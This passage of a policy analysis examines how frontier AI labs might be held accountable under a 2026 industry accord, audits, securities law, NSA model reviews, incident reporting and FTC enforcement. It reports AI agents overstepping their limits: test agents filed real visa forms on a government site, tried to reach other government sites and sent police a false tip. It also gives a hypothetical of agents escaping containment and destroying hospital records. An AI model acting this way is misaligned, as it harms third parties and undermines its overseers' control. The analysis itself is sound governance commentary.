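The companies largely wrote their own terms. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Zuckerberg got the idea for the accord from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson. He then circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang gathered support for it. By some accounts, administration officials also helped shape the text. The industry's role in writing the first draft helps explain why the text has no penalties or timeline. That role isn't necessarily bad, since the labs know best which controls are practical.

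### What "morally binding" leaves out

A "morally binding" promise is not legally binding. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave or promised something in exchange, which the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the standard summary of American contract law, calls consideration. The government doesn't appear to have given the companies anything for their signatures. The terms are also too vague for a judge to apply easily. For example, a company that still has no outside auditor in 2028 could argue that it never agreed to a date.

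In comments to the news agency AFP, French lawyer Eric Barbry asked, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" He considers the audit the strongest measure in the accord but doubts that it will prevent incidents, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Eight days before the lunch, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada but not the United States, had called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models.

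Barbry also said that companies can't just ignore such codes, especially when calls for regulation are growing. That seems right, because a signed promise gives customers, journalists and members of Congress a standard to hold the company to. The task force has a working group on the accord, so someone in government will at least be asking about it. Once a company tells the public that it is keeping the promise, it has made a factual claim. If the claim is false, the FTC can pursue it as deception, and investors can sue. Kupor's argument about securities law relies on the investors.

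### What an outside audit would involve

The accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator", which can be quite different jobs. An evaluator might spend a week trying to make one model help with a cyberattack. An auditor would also check who at the company reads the alarms from its monitoring software, and whether anyone has ever stopped a release because of one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". It also proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. According to the paper, even the best outside assessments of AI companies today lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors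 who draw extensively on non-public information.

The accord has no such scale, so a company could meet its terms with a narrow test or an internal team with a narrow remit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists choices a company has to make before the team can start. The team might examine the models themselves, the systems around them (access controls, logging, the protection of model weights), or the way managers and directors make decisions. The company could employ the auditors itself, hire an outside firm or do both. It also has to decide how often they check. An annual review of access controls and a monthly review of release decisions would both count as internal audit, but only the second would have much chance of catching a rushed release.

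### From an audit finding to a lawsuit

The officials' argument about lawsuits probably combines state corporate law, which governs what directors must do when they receive a warning, with federal securities law, which governs what the company may then tell investors.

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts have done much to define directors' duties. In *In re Caremark* (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can also be liable if they have such a system and consciously fail to oversee it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court applied these duties to the board of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people.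 The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for keeping informed about food safety, and the court let a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors go ahead.

The accord would give AI companies a board committee that receives written audit reports, which Blue Bell lacked. Once the committee has a report, its members can't credibly claim they didn't know what it said. This is the best argument for Kupor's view, although the committee also protects directors, because nobody can accuse them of having no oversight system at all.

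The federal part comes from section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5. Together they prohibit false statements, and misleading half-truths, about facts that matter to investors. Investors who sue must generally prove that:

- the company made a false or misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would consider important;
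- it did so knowingly or recklessly;
- they relied on the statement when they bought or sold;
- the falsehood caused them a financial loss, as the Supreme Court stressed in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005).

The commission can also sue, and it doesn't have to prove that any investor lost money. An audit report helps either kind of plaintiff because it is evidence of what the company knew.

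Suppose a listed AI company worth $1 trillion hires an auditor to test the software that keeps its agents inside their test environment. In March the auditor tells the board committee that agents escaped in 12 of 200 trials. Engineers say fixing the software would delay the next model by eight weeks. The committee files the report and does nothing. The company releases the model in April, and its chief executive tells investors that independent auditors have confirmed that the containment works. In July an agent escapes and destroys the records of a hospital chain. The audit report leaks, and the shares fall by 10%, wiping out $100 billion of market value.

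Investors who bought shares between April and July can now sue the company and its chief executive for fraud. Other shareholders can sue the directors on the company's behalf for ignoring the warning. The commission can open its own case. If the directors had foreseen these cases in March, an eight-week delay would have seemed minor by comparison. This is roughly how the threat of liability could take the place of a regulator, even if no official understood containment software.

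Something similar has already happened to Google, one of the signatories. In March 2018 it discovered a bug that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. It didn't disclose the bug until The Wall Street Journal reported it in October, and in the meantime its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, a federal appeals court let their main claims proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024, about 0.1% of its revenue that year. The users whose data the bug had exposed sued separately and settled for $7.5 million.

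### Where the chain breaks

The investors' lawsuits would not compensate the hospitals or their patients, who would have to sue for negligence. If the agent had destroyed the records of a small charity abroad, the share price might not have moved, leaving investors with no loss to recover. Investors' losses can therefore be a very poor measure of the harm a model did.

OpenAI's recent history suggests that investors may tolerate a company ignoring safety warnings. On September 29, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was then seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The deal had not closed, so this is weak evidence, but a company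 that expected investors to punish it for ignoring warnings would hardly have sought that valuation.

A company's silence can also defeat an investor's claim. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates the rule against misleading statements only if it turns something the company did say into a half-truth. If the chief executive in the example had never mentioned the audit, the investors' case would have been much weaker. The accord doesn't provide for companies to publish their audits. The threat of lawsuits could therefore leave the public knowing less about safety, because a cautious lawyer might advise a lab to have the audit done and say as little as possible about it.

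A company can also disclose a danger without reducing it. In its leaked prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who had read that warning would find it hard to claim later that the company hadn't disclosed the danger. The warning wouldn't excuse a false statement about a specific audit, but securities law would let Anthropic keep taking the risk it had described.

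The case against the directors is also hard to win. The judge in *Caremark* called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Directors who respond to a warning in good faith are usually safe, even if their response is poor. After Russian hackers used software from SolarWinds to break into its customers' networks in 2020, shareholders accused the company's directors of neglecting cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022. It found no bad faith and stressed that earlier successful cases had generally involved companies that broke the law, while this one concerned a business risk.

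This is a serious problem with using director liability as a substitute for AI legislation. Blue Bell operated under food safety laws, but an AI company that ignores an auditor's warning may have broken no safety law, so a court could treat the decision as a business judgement that went wrong. State laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, would strengthen a claim against the directors. Kupor's mechanism would therefore work better alongside laws of this kind, which he wants to postpone.

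Private companies are harder to hold accountable. OpenAI and Anthropic were both still private at the end of September. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, while Sam Altman said OpenAI would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". The fraud rules also cover private companies. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with misleading its investors. But a private company usually doesn't have to file public quarterly reports, and it has no daily share price that could fall. Its investors must also prove that they personally relied on the false statement. Investors in a listed company can often skip that step, because the Supreme Court in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) let courts presume that they relied on the market price.

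A public listing would strengthen the mechanism considerably. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But if Altman is waiting to list because he fears that public shareholders would make safety decisions harder, he presumably expects them to push for speed, while Kupor's argument depends on them pushing for care.

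OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the business affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, not outsiders, and in a private company they need at least 2% of the shares.

Auditors have their own reasons to be lenient. Under the accord each lab chooses its auditor and presumably pays it, so an auditor who reports problems may lose the next contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on this problem with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, plants picked and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some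 plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

An AI audit requires more judgement than a smokestack reading, so auditors may have even more room to skew the result. The remedy of a common fund, random assignment and spot checks would be fairly simple to copy, but the accord includes none of these. Financial auditing has had stronger safeguards since 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

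Finally, investors sue after the damage. In the example, the auditor knew about the flaw in March, and for four months nobody outside the company had both the knowledge and the power to order a repair. A bank examiner who found an equally dangerous weakness could press the bank to fix it at once. Fear of a lawsuit may lead directors to act early, but this deterrent is limited because shareholders can't lose more than their whole investment. A company facing a small chance of causing trillions of dollars of harm has no more to lose in court than one that risks only bankruptcy. The claim that securities law "rivals" government oversight is plausible when a listed company lies about a known flaw and its shares fall, but much weaker for the disasters that worry people most.

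### A regulator run by the industry

If individual companies are too weak a check on themselves, they might check each other through a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that writes and enforces rules for its members. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects Clayton to give the six signatories "an implicit green light" to form one. Nguyen set out the idea on October 7 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. The accord itself mentions only regular meetings on standards.

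The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Clayton supervised it as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. FINRA writes rules for brokers, sends examiners into their offices and fines firms that break the rules. It can also expel a firm or ban an individual from the business. Industry fees pay for much of this, and FINRA can hire people who understand trading better than most civil servants do.

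But FINRA is only partly self-regulatory. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so expulsion can put a broker out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules, and a broker who loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the commission and then to a federal court. A club of AI companies would have none of this support. Microsoft and Amazon have already stayed out, and a member that disliked a ruling could leave.

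Competition law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. If six competitors agreed to delay their releases by two months, or refused to work with a lab that failed their tests, someone would probably sue. Government supervision gives FINRA a good deal of protection from such claims. An AI body without that supervision would be safest legally if it issued mild guidelines and imposed no penalties.

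Government supervision can also fail. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without uncovering his fraud, and FINRA's own 2009 review concluded that its examiners had come across facts they should have pursued.

### Nguyen's conditions

Nguyen thinks self-regulation can work, provided the organisation and the task force avoid five traps.

The most basic problem is letting the companies decide what "safe" means. Nguyen predicts that, left alone, they would measure whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in cyber, biological and chemical work, and how well people can control it. That would leave out others' concerns. Intelligence agencies want to know whether a model can produce insights that ought to be classified, and civil society groups worry about leaks of personal data. So Nguyen wants the task force to link the organisation to a research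 centre with experience in testing frontier models, such as Sandia National Laboratories. Civil society groups would nominate a technology policy organisation to represent them on harms such as those to children.

Nguyen's second recommendation is to make the body more legitimate by adding a class of members from government laboratories, public interest groups, and banks and healthcare companies that use frontier models. FINRA has thousands of members, and its board includes directors from outside the industry who can resist capture by a few big firms. A body of six labs would start with neither advantage. The added members would advise on standards. If the labs rejected their advice, these members could say so publicly or appeal to an overseer chosen by the task force. Allied bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute would also have a forum to comment.

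The third recommendation is a joint procedure for notifying the government of major security incidents. The other two concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and competition with China. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, lists dialogue between the United States and China among Nguyen's priorities. An American industry body has limited power in both areas. A lab can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded, and Chinese developers are unlikely to follow rules written by their American rivals.

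Nguyen's proposals on membership would make the organisation more open, but the outside members would only advise, whereas FINRA's governors from outside the industry can vote. Nguyen's overseer would hear complaints and make the process more transparent, but an official chosen by the task force would have no new legal power to overrule the labs. Nguyen expects the task force to consider whether the organisation needs backing from an executive order or a law. The brokers' history suggests it would need a law. They founded a voluntary body, the Investment Bankers Conference, in 1936, but it had little power over firms that didn't join. Two years later Congress passed the Maloney Act, which allowed brokers to form associations with disciplinary powers under the Securities and Exchange Commission's supervision.

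## Accountability to the government: reviews, incident reports and enforcement

Since June 2026 the Trump administration has opened several channels for government officials to check on frontier labs. Unlike the auditors and directors a lab hires, these officials don't answer to the lab, but most of the channels still depend on the labs' cooperation.

| Channel | What goes in | Who acts | What comes out | Can a company refuse? |
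|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model review | A model before release | National Security Agency, Commerce Department and others | A private assessment, and early access for chosen partners | Yes, on paper |
| Incident reports | News of hacks, escapes and other failures | Emil Michael's committee | Early warnings to the government | Probably, since no general federal law requires reports |
| Accord working group | The promises companies made in September | Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross | Talks with the labs | Yes |
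| Infrastructure work | Attacks and weaknesses at banks, hospitals and utilities | Scott Kupor's committee | Options for encouraging more reports | Yes |
| FTC investigation | Documents and testimony | Federal Trade Commission | A settlement, a lawsuit or nothing | No, a court can enforce the demand |

### How a model review works

Trump set up the current reviews on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. An executive order tells federal agencies what to do, but it generally can't impose new duties on private companies, so this one relies on volunteers. The process has five steps:

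1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building will be covered.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners".
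5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before everyone else has it.

The order makes only the government's own tasks compulsory. It also bars reading these steps as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

The 30-day limit was a compromise. An unsigned draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under the order, the 30 days run up to the day the trusted partners get the model, although Breaking Defense (2026) described them as running up to its publication. The partners get the model before the public does, so more than 30 days could pass between the start of a review and a public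 launch. The order sets no minimum, so a company that gave officials three days would comply.

The order doesn't mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation centre. It names Commerce only as a department to consult, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which CAISI is part of, and even that was a late addition to the May draft. CAISI's testing is based on separate, older agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that those agreements left out other frontier companies and didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. Commerce therefore examines models, but an intelligence agency decides which ones are covered.

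Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights this choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian one. A decent argument for the choice is that the NSA employs some of the government's best hackers and can compare a model with secret techniques that a civilian tester may never have seen. But the NSA works in secret by habit and by law, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether its threshold is sensible.

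The order's tests are also narrow. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not meet the order's definition, even if it could help someone design a dangerous biological virus or often ignored its instructions. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a wider shift in the focus of federal policy, from whether AI systems follow human values to security against attack.

Breaking Defense reported that companies can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, since the order directs the agency to run its tests whatever the companies do. That is true of models already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. But the NSA can't demand an unreleased model under the order, so a company could avoid a review before release by saying nothing about the model until launch day.

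### The unpublished framework

Officials completed the voluntary part of the system in early August and presented it at the White House on August 4 to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration then declined to publish it. Most public information about it comes from people familiar with the briefing and from press reports, which Nolan (2026) brings together in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

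By these accounts, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security. It doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. A mixed group of officials will then review it, with no single agency in charge. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the company's employees can make only limited use of it.

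The limit on employees could be the most useful part. Labs often use a new model internally for weeks before selling it, and an unreleased OpenAI model was partly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face over the summer. Reviews limited to whether the public should have a model would not cover this danger. But the limit on employees apparently applies only during the review, and a company that submits a nearly finished model may already have been using it for some time.

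Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Nolan found disagreement about who benefits. Their developers avoid a review, but customers might prefer a closed model that seems to have the government's approval. The framework also misses the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American review probably could not have covered them.

It is also unclear what happens if reviewers find something alarming. Nothing in the order lets them block a release, and reports of the framework don't mention such a power. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about frontier models would attract hackers.

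### Licensing in all but name?

The progressive think tank behind Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the reviews are voluntary "in name only". The argument depends on events in June more than on the text of the order:

- On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both.
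- On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said that it was doing so at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.
- On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

Export controls restrict what foreigners can receive. The operator of a public chatbot can't easily tell which users are foreign, which is presumably why an export rule cut off Americans too. The think tank argues that a company that has just seen the government take a rival's best product off the market will find it hard to refuse a polite request. It doesn't claim that any one of these steps amounts to licensing.

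That seems right about the incentive, but the evidence is thin. The government restricted one company and another complied soon afterwards, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be careful with a strong model. The think tank also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The restrictions did not last, and a newer version of Fable has been generally available since November.

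Critics on the right have made the same charge. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. An ordinary licence comes with published criteria and usually a right of appeal, but the June controls offered companies little of either. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court. Officials may therefore have more discretion than the word "licensing" suggests, although the word overstates the government's formal power over a release.

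In response to the secrecy, 28 organisations sent Trump a joint letter on September 9, published by the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen to R Street and the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that there might be good reasons to keep parts of the framework confidential, but wanted its standards, requirements, structure and operating details made public. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could encourage regulatory capture and make it harder for smaller and open-source labs to compete, and that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own law.

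The White House doesn't seem to have replied to the letter in public. In June, spokeswoman Liz Huston defended the order to The New York Times as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security", as quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. She said this two months before officials decided to keep the framework private, so it doesn't answer the signatories' complaint.

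Keeping the NSA's tests secret is easier to defend. If the agency published them, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign hackers would learn which abilities the agency considers dangerous. But these risks don't explain why the public can't know who conducts a review, what counts as a trusted partner or what a company can do if it disagrees with the result.

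Kupor objects to rules that assume a "static set of knowledge", so he has an obvious reason to like an unpublished framework, which officials can revise whenever the technology changes. But outsiders cannot tell when officials have revised it, or whether they applied the same version to two rival companies.

### What the task force set up in October

The reviews predate the Super Intelligence Force, which held its first full meeting on October 15. The group adopted its charter and commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology (PCAST), which gives the president outside scientific advice. According to Gold, the council will look at the dangers AI poses to computer systems and critical infrastructure, at biosecurity and other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and at how to control models and hold someone accountable for them.

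This list is broader than the one the NSA is testing for, which is encouraging. Clayton told CNBC the next day that David Sacks would lead a risk study, presumably the same one. If so, Sacks, a critic of new AI regulation, will be in charge of describing the risks that might justify it.

Clayton also described three committees, which Reuters lists in *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Andrew Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run the working group on the White House Accord. Clayton said the task force had set out "a protocol and a path" for making sure companies implement the accord. Such a protocol is useful, but the task force has not said what it will do if a company breaks its promises.

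Responsibility for AI's effects on jobs is less clear. Reuters summarized Clayton as saying that effects on workers and the economy would be "reported to the Department of Labor", which leaves open who will measure them. None of the three committees has the subject in its title, a notable gap for a group that has to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

Attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg obtained and Stan relays. That fits Kupor's view that legislation would be premature. It also means that each committee can use only the powers its members already have.

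By December 5 the task force had used 51 of its 120 days, counting from the meeting. It had adopted a charter, met twice as a full group and issued one stern warning to the industry. It had not released any recommendations, a standard for reporting incidents or the PCAST report. The final report isn't due until February, so this isn't necessarily a sign of failure. But PCAST will have to finish well before then for its findings to influence the task force's.

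### The visa applications

The task force had its first test on October 8, six days before that meeting, when Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. A department official said staff had processed none of them and nobody had broken into the department's systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder.

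Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the applications were incomplete and that the agents submitted them after the practice environments for their tests failed to load. Cross writes for a small specialist site, but the explanation is plausible, since an agent told to fill out a form on a mock website might well look for the real one if the mock didn't appear. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that agents had also tried to gain access to other government websites on their own.

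On October 9, Anthropic briefed the task force and, late in the day, published its own account. The task force's leaders responded with a statement much harsher than the State Department's description of events. They called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and to help anyone it had harmed. They also told the whole industry to report incidents immediately, repair the damage, cooperate with federal and state police and put safeguards in place. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote, adding that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated.

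The statement came out in the name of the task force's leaders, including Kupor, three days before his CNBC interview. He had therefore already backed this demand when he spoke there about holding companies accountable.

Curi and colleagues point out that the leaders named no penalty for a company that stays silent. The leaders also didn't cite a law. Their statement mentions a "memorandum of understanding" with the labs, which seems to be the accord. The accord's layers of monitoring and auditing end with a committee of the company's own board, and none of them requires a report to the government. California's SB 53 does require large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. But its definition of those incidents focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a batch of half-finished visa forms probably wouldn't qualify.

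The dates also suggest that slow detection was a bigger problem than "delayed notification". Anthropic found the incidents in late September, so it took perhaps two weeks to report them. The first application was already more than four months old by then. Some lawmakers want a deadline of roughly 72 hours from discovery, which would have sped up the report but not the discovery. To find such incidents sooner, a lab has to watch its agents more closely during tests, and an outsider has to be able to check that it does.

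Anthropic has since changed its evaluation process, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Publicity may have been enough to prompt the change without a fine. But Anthropic came forward voluntarily, and publicity is unlikely to work as well on a company that hides its incidents.

### Michael's warning system

The White House asked Michael's committee to develop ways for labs to provide "early warnings and systemized notifications" of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". A jailbreak is a trick that makes a model ignore its safety rules. The committee had not published the national standards for these reports by early December.

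The list is very broad. Users jailbreak popular models all the time, and a government office that received a notice about each jailbreak would soon stop reading the notices. If the committee asks only for serious cases, it has to define "serious", and labs will decide close cases in their own favour. The committee also has to decide when the reporting period starts, because a company might learn of a strange log entry on Monday, suspect an escape on Thursday and confirm it three weeks later.

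A harder problem is what the government may do with a report. Michael wants labs to be candid, but he belongs to the same small task force as Ferguson, whose committee deals with law enforcement. A lab's lawyer would have to assume that anything the lab tells Michael could reach the FTC. Anthropic disclosed its incidents in October and received a public rebuke the same day, which won't have reassured anyone.

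Aviation has had a partial solution to this since 1976, when pilots began reporting their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that wasn't a crime or an accident. AI labs are much richer than pilots and could abuse a similar waiver, so it should probably not cover incidents that hurt someone. But without some such protection, voluntary reports will tend to come mostly from the companies that least need oversight.

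### Banks, hospitals and utilities

Kupor's committee deals with the potential victims of AI-assisted attacks, a threat that has grown quickly this autumn. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is more than seven times the spring's daily rate, though only some of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's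 *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026).

The British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. This supports Kupor's decision to focus on banks and power companies, because an organization that installs security updates is safer whichever model an attacker uses. Many of the attackers used cheap open models or bought access from illegal resellers. Reviewing closed models before release would have done little to stop attacks that used open ones.

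The committee relies on information that companies often prefer not to share. A utility that admits to a weakness may face a lawsuit or scrutiny from its regulator. At its November meeting, the task force looked at ways to protect operators from these risks.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives companies some protection. It supports the sharing of information about digital threats among businesses and with the government, and it protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise violate wiretapping rules. Reuters noted after the meeting that the law is due to expire in December 2026. Only Congress can renew it, and if it expires, Kupor will be asking companies to share more just as they lose legal protection for doing so.

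The task force also lacks the obvious partner for this work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, normally helps infrastructure operators defend themselves. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) describes the agency as "nowhere to be seen" in the new project. Kupor's four or five full-time colleagues can't replace an agency that already has relationships with thousands of operators.

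Other federal efforts overlap with Kupor's. The June order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. In mid-July the White House said it would formally bring these companies and operators together to share information about vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). This was probably the same clearinghouse. The June order also asked the Homeland Security Department to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Kupor already had a small part in the plan as head of OPM, which had 60 days to expand the Tech Force's hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

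If banks and hospitals report attacks promptly, his committee could still give the government a way to check what the labs tell it, which the other channels lack. An agent that escapes from a lab leaves traces on other organizations' servers, so a victim's report would expose a lab that had kept quiet. But this check has limits, because victims may not notice what happened. The State Department apparently learned about the 20 visa applications only when Anthropic called.

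### Who can punish a company

Clayton told CNBC on October 16 that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing by AI companies. The FTC had already opened an investigation of possible consumer protection violations over the summer, and in mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic as part of it. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026).

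Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

Courts can enforce these demands, unlike anything the task force can send. A company that ignores one can face a court order, and then punishment for contempt if it still refuses. The investigation began before the task force existed and would continue if Trump dissolved the group.

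To win a case, the FTC has to prove that a company's conduct was deceptive or unfair. Deception usually means a misleading claim that matters to customers, such as a false statement that agents can't leave their test environment. Conduct is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed the commission to treat a hotel chain's weak cybersecurity as an unfair practice after hackers stole guests' payment details. The same reasoning could apply to a lab with weak containment.

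It would fit some incidents badly, including the one involving the visa forms. Injury would be hard to prove in an unfairness claim, because the State Department isn't a consumer and the forms don't seem to have cost anyone money. A deception claim would depend on what Anthropic had told its customers.

The penalties also come late for a field that changes as quickly as AI. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ended its main way of recovering consumers' money in court. A first case therefore often ends in a settlement that imposes conditions for 20 years, with fines if the company breaks them. Facebook accepted such a settlement in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

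A settlement with OpenAI or Anthropic could still make the outside audits they promised in September a legal duty, which the accord can't do. Facebook's settlement required an outside assessment of its privacy practices every two years, and an AI company's could require the same for safety. But these assessments don't always catch problems. Facebook's assessors approved its privacy controls while Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was using data from tens of millions of its users.

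The Justice Department can seek heavier penalties, but its cases are harder to prove. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. Those laws require intent or knowledge, so careless supervision of an agent isn't in itself a federal hacking crime. They suit cases against a criminal who uses an agent to rob a bank. If a lab's agent gets out of a test and attacks a stranger's server, prosecutors would normally need to find someone at the company who intended it to break in, and often there won't be such a person.

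### What the task force cannot compel

Without statutory authority, the task force can only ask for a model, a report or an explanation, and embarrass a company that refuses. Calling a duty "not optional" doesn't create that authority. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), President Truman also cited national security to justify seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power.

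The task force's members and their colleagues do have powers, however. Commerce can restrict exports, as it did with Mythos and Fable. The Pentagon, where Michael works, buys AI systems and can stop. The Center for American Progress notes that the Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic since February and that the administration has gone to court to defend its designation of the company as a "supply chain risk". So a lab can legally turn down a request from the task force, but it may have good reason to worry about its next contract or launch.

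These measures can make a company cooperate, but they are a poor way to hold it accountable for safety. They work best on companies that sell to the government or that the administration already dislikes, and a lab can't find out in advance what conduct will trigger them. A lab with a good safety record and bad relations with the White House could fare worse than one with a bad safety record and good relations.

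## What commentators said about the task force's chances

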